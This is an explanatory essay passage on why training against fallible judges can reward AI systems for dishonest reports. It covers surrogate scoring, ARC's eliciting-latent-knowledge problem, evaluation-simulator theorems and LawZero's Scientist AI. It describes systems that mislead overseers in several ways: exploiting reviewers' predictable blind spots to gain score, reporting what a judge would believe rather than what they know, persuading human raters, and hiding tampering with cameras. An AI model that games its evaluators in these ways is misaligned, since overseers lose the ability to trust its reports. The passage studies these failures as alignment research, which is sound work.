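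The reviewer flags 27% of programs like this one, so training on her verdicts moves the system's forecasts towards 0.27, even if the system doesn't intend to mislead anyone. In the same way, next-word training teaches a language model how often people write "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is".

If the reviewer does see the system's report, the system may be able to influence her verdict. A system that could persuade her that a program was sound would earn a perfect score by doing so and reporting 0. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training language models on people's judgements, rewards answers for their effect on the person judging. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that this favours answers that steer people over answers that inform them.

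### Correcting the score

If the developer knows how often the reviewer errs, the simplest correction is to divide the report by 0.3, which recovers 0.9. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) describes how to correct the score instead, so that the system does best by reporting 0.9.

Let m be the share of faulty programs that the reviewer misses and f the share of sound programs that she flags. S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) are the ordinary scores for a report of r when there is a fault and when there is none. The *surrogate score* is

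[(1 − f) × S(r, 1) − m × S(r, 0)] / (1 − m − f)

if she flags the program, and

[(1 − m) × S(r, 0) − f × S(r, 1)] / (1 − m − f)

if she doesn't. In the example m is 0.7 and f is 0, so a flagged program earns [S(r, 1) − 0.7 × S(r, 0)] / 0.3 and an unflagged one earns S(r, 0).

If the program has a fault, the system receives the first amount 30% of the time and the second 70% of the time, which averages exactly S(r, 1). If the program is sound, she never flags it, so the system receives S(r, 0). In both cases, the system earns on average what it would have earned if the developer had known the truth.

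| Score and report | If she flags it | If she doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, report of 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Quadratic, report of 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Surrogate, report of 0.27 | −0.61 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Surrogate, report of 0.9 | 2.86 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

The correction makes individual scores vary more. If the reviewer found only 3% of faults, a report of 0.9 would earn about 27 points when she flagged the program and 0.19 when she didn't, so the developer would need far more examples for the errors to average out. If she flagged 30% of faulty programs and 30% of sound ones, m and f would add up to 1 and the formula would divide by zero. No other formula would help, because her verdicts would contain no information about which programs were faulty.

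The developer also needs to know the judge's error rates accurately. If the judge finds 30% of faults but the developer thinks she finds 60%, the system gets its best expected score by reporting 0.45.

Liu and Chen show how to estimate the error rates without knowing any true answers. The developer gives each program to three reviewers and counts how often a given reviewer flags a program, how often a given pair both flag it, and how often all three do. These frequencies determine the average error rates and the share of faulty programs, as long as the developer knows whether more or fewer than half the programs are faulty.

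This calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent once we know whether a program is faulty. Suppose 40% of programs are faulty, and all three reviewers flag the same 30% of the faulty programs and no others. Each reviewer then flags 12% of all programs, and they always agree. The formulas would imply that only 12% of programs are faulty and that the reviewers never make a mistake.

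Liu and Chen tested the method on seven sets of human judgements. Its estimates were close to the true error rates on questions about American state capitals. On questions about skin lesions, it estimated error rates of 13% and 29%, when the true rates were 29% and 43%. Shared mistakes would produce underestimates like these, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

### Mistakes the system can foresee

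The surrogate score averages over the reviewer's mistakes as if every fault had the same 70% chance of escaping her. Even with the correct error rates, this is safe only if the system's evidence reveals nothing about her verdict beyond what it reveals about whether the program has a fault, a condition called conditional independence.

Suppose instead that 30% of faults are obvious and she always finds them, while the other 70% are subtle and she never does. Her average detection rate is unchanged, but the system can distinguish the two kinds. It assigns a 90% probability to a fault in one program, and can tell that any fault there would be subtle. She will certainly not flag the program, so the surrogate score will be S(r, 0) and the system scores best by reporting 0.

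Another program looks equally likely to have a fault, but any fault would be obvious, so the chance that the judge will flag it is 0.9. The surrogate score allows for misses that won't happen, so it overcorrects, and the best report is 1.

The system assigns a probability of 0.9 in both cases but reports 0 in one and 1 in the other. If 30% of such programs are of the obvious kind, this strategy averages 1.6 points, compared with 0.91 for honest reporting. Even a system that reported the correct answer for every program would average only 1 point.

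A rough idea of the reviewer's weaknesses is enough to distort the system's reports. If the system thinks the reviewer would find a particular fault with probability c, its best report is 0.9 × c / 0.3, capped at 1. When c is 0.2, its best report is 0.6.

The developer could use a separate error rate for each kind of fault, but would have to know which programs might contain subtle faults. No correction could help with those programs, because the reviewer gives them all the same verdict. Liu and Chen assume conditional independence throughout and leave correlated signals to later work.

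The oil company didn't need to assume independence, because the result of drilling determined both Ann's and Ben's scores, however their evidence was related. Independence matters here because the system is scored against the reviewer's opinion instead of a drilling result, and the system may have information about her opinion that the developer lacks.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described a more general version of this problem. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict what security cameras will show, then uses it to choose actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever is really happening. The model may represent the tampering internally, because it needs to do so to predict the pictures.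 The problem is how to train the model to report such facts when the developer can't see them.

In ARC's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The developer trains a *reporter*, an extra part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. In easy cases, people can see the answer and reward the reporter for giving it.

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* contrasts two reporters that could result from this training. A *direct translator* answers with what the system has worked out about the vault. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both are right whenever the person is right. If a thief replaces the diamond and feeds the cameras a false picture, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator says that the diamond is safe.

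ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new training strategies. It said that for every strategy it had considered, it could describe a case where the model would give clearly bad answers even though it had the information to give better ones. ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, but acknowledged that such cases might not arise in practice.

### Honest answers and true ones

Friedl and colleagues formulated the problem mathematically. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the answer the system considers most likely. In one of their examples, a football referee relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly tell him a player is offside and he rules accordingly, his decision is honest but not truthful.

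This definition of honesty concerns a best guess, whereas Savage wanted a probability. Under it, a system that gives a fault a 51% chance and one that gives it a 99% chance are both honest if they say "faulty". Friedl and colleagues chose the definition partly because language models usually make plain assertions.

Some reviewer errors distort the probability a system reports without changing its best yes-or-no answer. Suppose the system gets one point whenever its answer matches the reviewer's, and she finds 60% of faults and raises no false alarms. If the system is 90% sure that a program is faulty, there is a 54% chance that she will flag it, so "faulty" is still the best answer. If the system is only 70% sure, that chance is 42%, and "not faulty" becomes the best answer. If she instead missed faults and raised false alarms at the same rate, below 50%, and her mistakes were random, they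 would never change the best answer.

Friedl and colleagues say that a judge makes *learnable mistakes* if, on some training question, the evidence available to the system makes one answer most likely to be true and a different one most likely to be the judge's. For example, when the system is 90% sure of a fault, the original reviewer, who finds 30% of faults, will still most likely report none. Friedl and colleagues prove that a fully capable system then gives the judge's most likely answer even though it believes another. They call such a system an *evaluation simulator*.

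A "fully capable" system gives the best-rewarded answers however circumstances change, which requires an accurate model of its surroundings. The theorem also assumes that the system's answer affects only its reward. Real systems fall short of this ideal, so the theorem describes what training rewards, not how far a particular model has moved toward it.

### A judge who is always right in training

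Removing every mistake from the training labels doesn't ensure that the system will report what it believes. Suppose the developer trains the system only on programs that the reviewer judges correctly. An honest system, which says what it believes, and an evaluation simulator, which says what the reviewer would conclude, then give the same answers and earn the same reward. If the developer asks after training about a program with a fault too subtle for the reviewer to find, the honest system says "faulty" and the evaluation simulator says "not faulty".

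Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem generalizes this case. It assumes that the judge is always right in training but would be wrong somewhere else. It also assumes that the training is *indifferent* between fully capable systems, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. The theorem concludes that the training may produce an evaluation simulator.

The theorem shows only that training may produce a dishonest system. It doesn't give a probability that this will happen, and it doesn't show that honest systems are impossible or that training can't favour them. The result depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, since training that could produce any capable system could obviously produce a dishonest one. The proof also shows that correct labels alone can't rule out the dishonest system.

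Real training methods may favor some systems over others. They might tend to produce the simpler system, for example, which might be the honest one. Developers would then need evidence about this tendency from something other than the labels. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. ARC considers translating between an AI system's model of the world and a human's to be the core difficulty, so the full problem is harder than the one in the theorem.

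### What a good score leaves open

Ann wants money, and the company pays her for each forecast. Friedl and colleagues point out that an AI developer is instead trying to shape what the system pursues, so that it answers honestly even when no reward follows.

Even a proper score on true outcomes doesn't guarantee honest reports on every question. Under a strictly proper rule, every dishonest report has a worse expected score than the honest one, but this applies only to questions that are scored.

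Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for a system that remains capable in new circumstances but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. This differs from a lack of skill, where even an honest system fails to report a subtle fault because it can't detect it. An evaluation simulator may detect the fault and use that knowledge to predict that the reviewer will miss it.

If an expert checked a random sample, like the one program in a hundred in the earlier example, a system would lose points for copying the ordinary reviewer's judgments on subtle faults. The problem remains for questions that no available expert can answer.

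### Better judges and smaller questions

A better reviewer reduces the distortion. If she found 90% of all faults, a system that was 90% sure of a fault would report 0.81 under the ordinary score. Other AI systems could help her by running tests or finding arguments. ARC objects that developers have limited computing power for training these assistants, so the main system may still understand things that the reviewer does not, even with their help.

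The developer can also plant faults that the reviewer is likely to miss. Because the developer knows the right label, a system that copies the reviewer's mistaken verdict loses points. A reader's summary on ARC's prize page describes a similar strategy for the vault, in which one person secretly tampers with it while others watch. The reply is that the system might learn to simulate somebody who knows all of that person's tricks. It would then answer correctly in training but could still give false answers about methods of tampering nobody had thought of.

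*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction because models can exploit imperfect judges, but this replaces the judge's errors with the problems of scoring models against one another.

Some hard questions have answers that are easy to check. A reviewer who can't find a fault in a program may still be able to confirm one if the system gives her an input that makes the program fail. But the developer has to reward these demonstrations separately. If the label were whether the system had demonstrated a fault, the system could withhold every demonstration, report a probability of 0 each time and get a perfect score. A separate reward would encourage it to reveal the faults it can demonstrate. It would still have no reason to mention a fault it strongly suspects but can't demonstrate.

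### Looking inside the system

ARC suspects that better data won't be enough and that training will have to take account of the model's internal structure. For instance, a developer might penalize complicated reporters, hoping that simulating a person is more complicated than reading the answer from the system's internal state. But if the system represents the vault as billions of particles, finding the diamond among them could be more complicated than predicting what a guard would think. The same objection applies to penalizing reporters that need a lot of computation.

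ARC's *ELK prize results* describes another approach, which rewards reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. The developer considers two situations that look the same on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, while a direct translator gives different ones. However, sensitivity alone doesn't ensure correct answers, because a reporter that called the stolen diamond safe and the safe one stolen would be just as sensitive.

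Probes have a related weakness. If a developer trains one on programs that the reviewer judged correctly, it may detect what she would say rather than whether a program is correct. The probes that failed on negated sentences showed that a probe's reading can match the truth in training but not elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues suggest using methods that read internal states to provide training feedback, but don't propose a solution of their own.

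### Systems designed to be honest

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit, LawZero, propose a design called *Scientist AI* that would build honesty into the system from the start. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

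LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a system that would learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true, instead of predicting which words people would write next, as a language model does. If a company claims that its program has no faults, the training data would record only that the company made the claim, leaving open whether it is true.

This removes one obvious reason for a system to repeat what people say. But people still have to decide which statements in the training data count as facts. A system could learn to estimate either whether a statement is true or whether those people would accept it as a fact. If they made no mistakes, both would fit the training data equally well. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI.

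LawZero could answer that its training isn't equally likely to produce the two habits. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that predictors with goals of their own make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. The impossibility theorem doesn't address this likelihood. But an evaluation simulator could predict the wrong thing without having any goals, so ruling out hidden goals wouldn't rule it out. LawZero says that its formal safety case rests on assumptions and covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals.

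Bengio doesn't claim to have fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He expects that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie, so people could trust its confident answers. Given strong evidence of a fault, it might report a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9, but not 0.01. An engineer could then safely release the programs it confidently called sound, but might have to hold back many others that it could have cleared.
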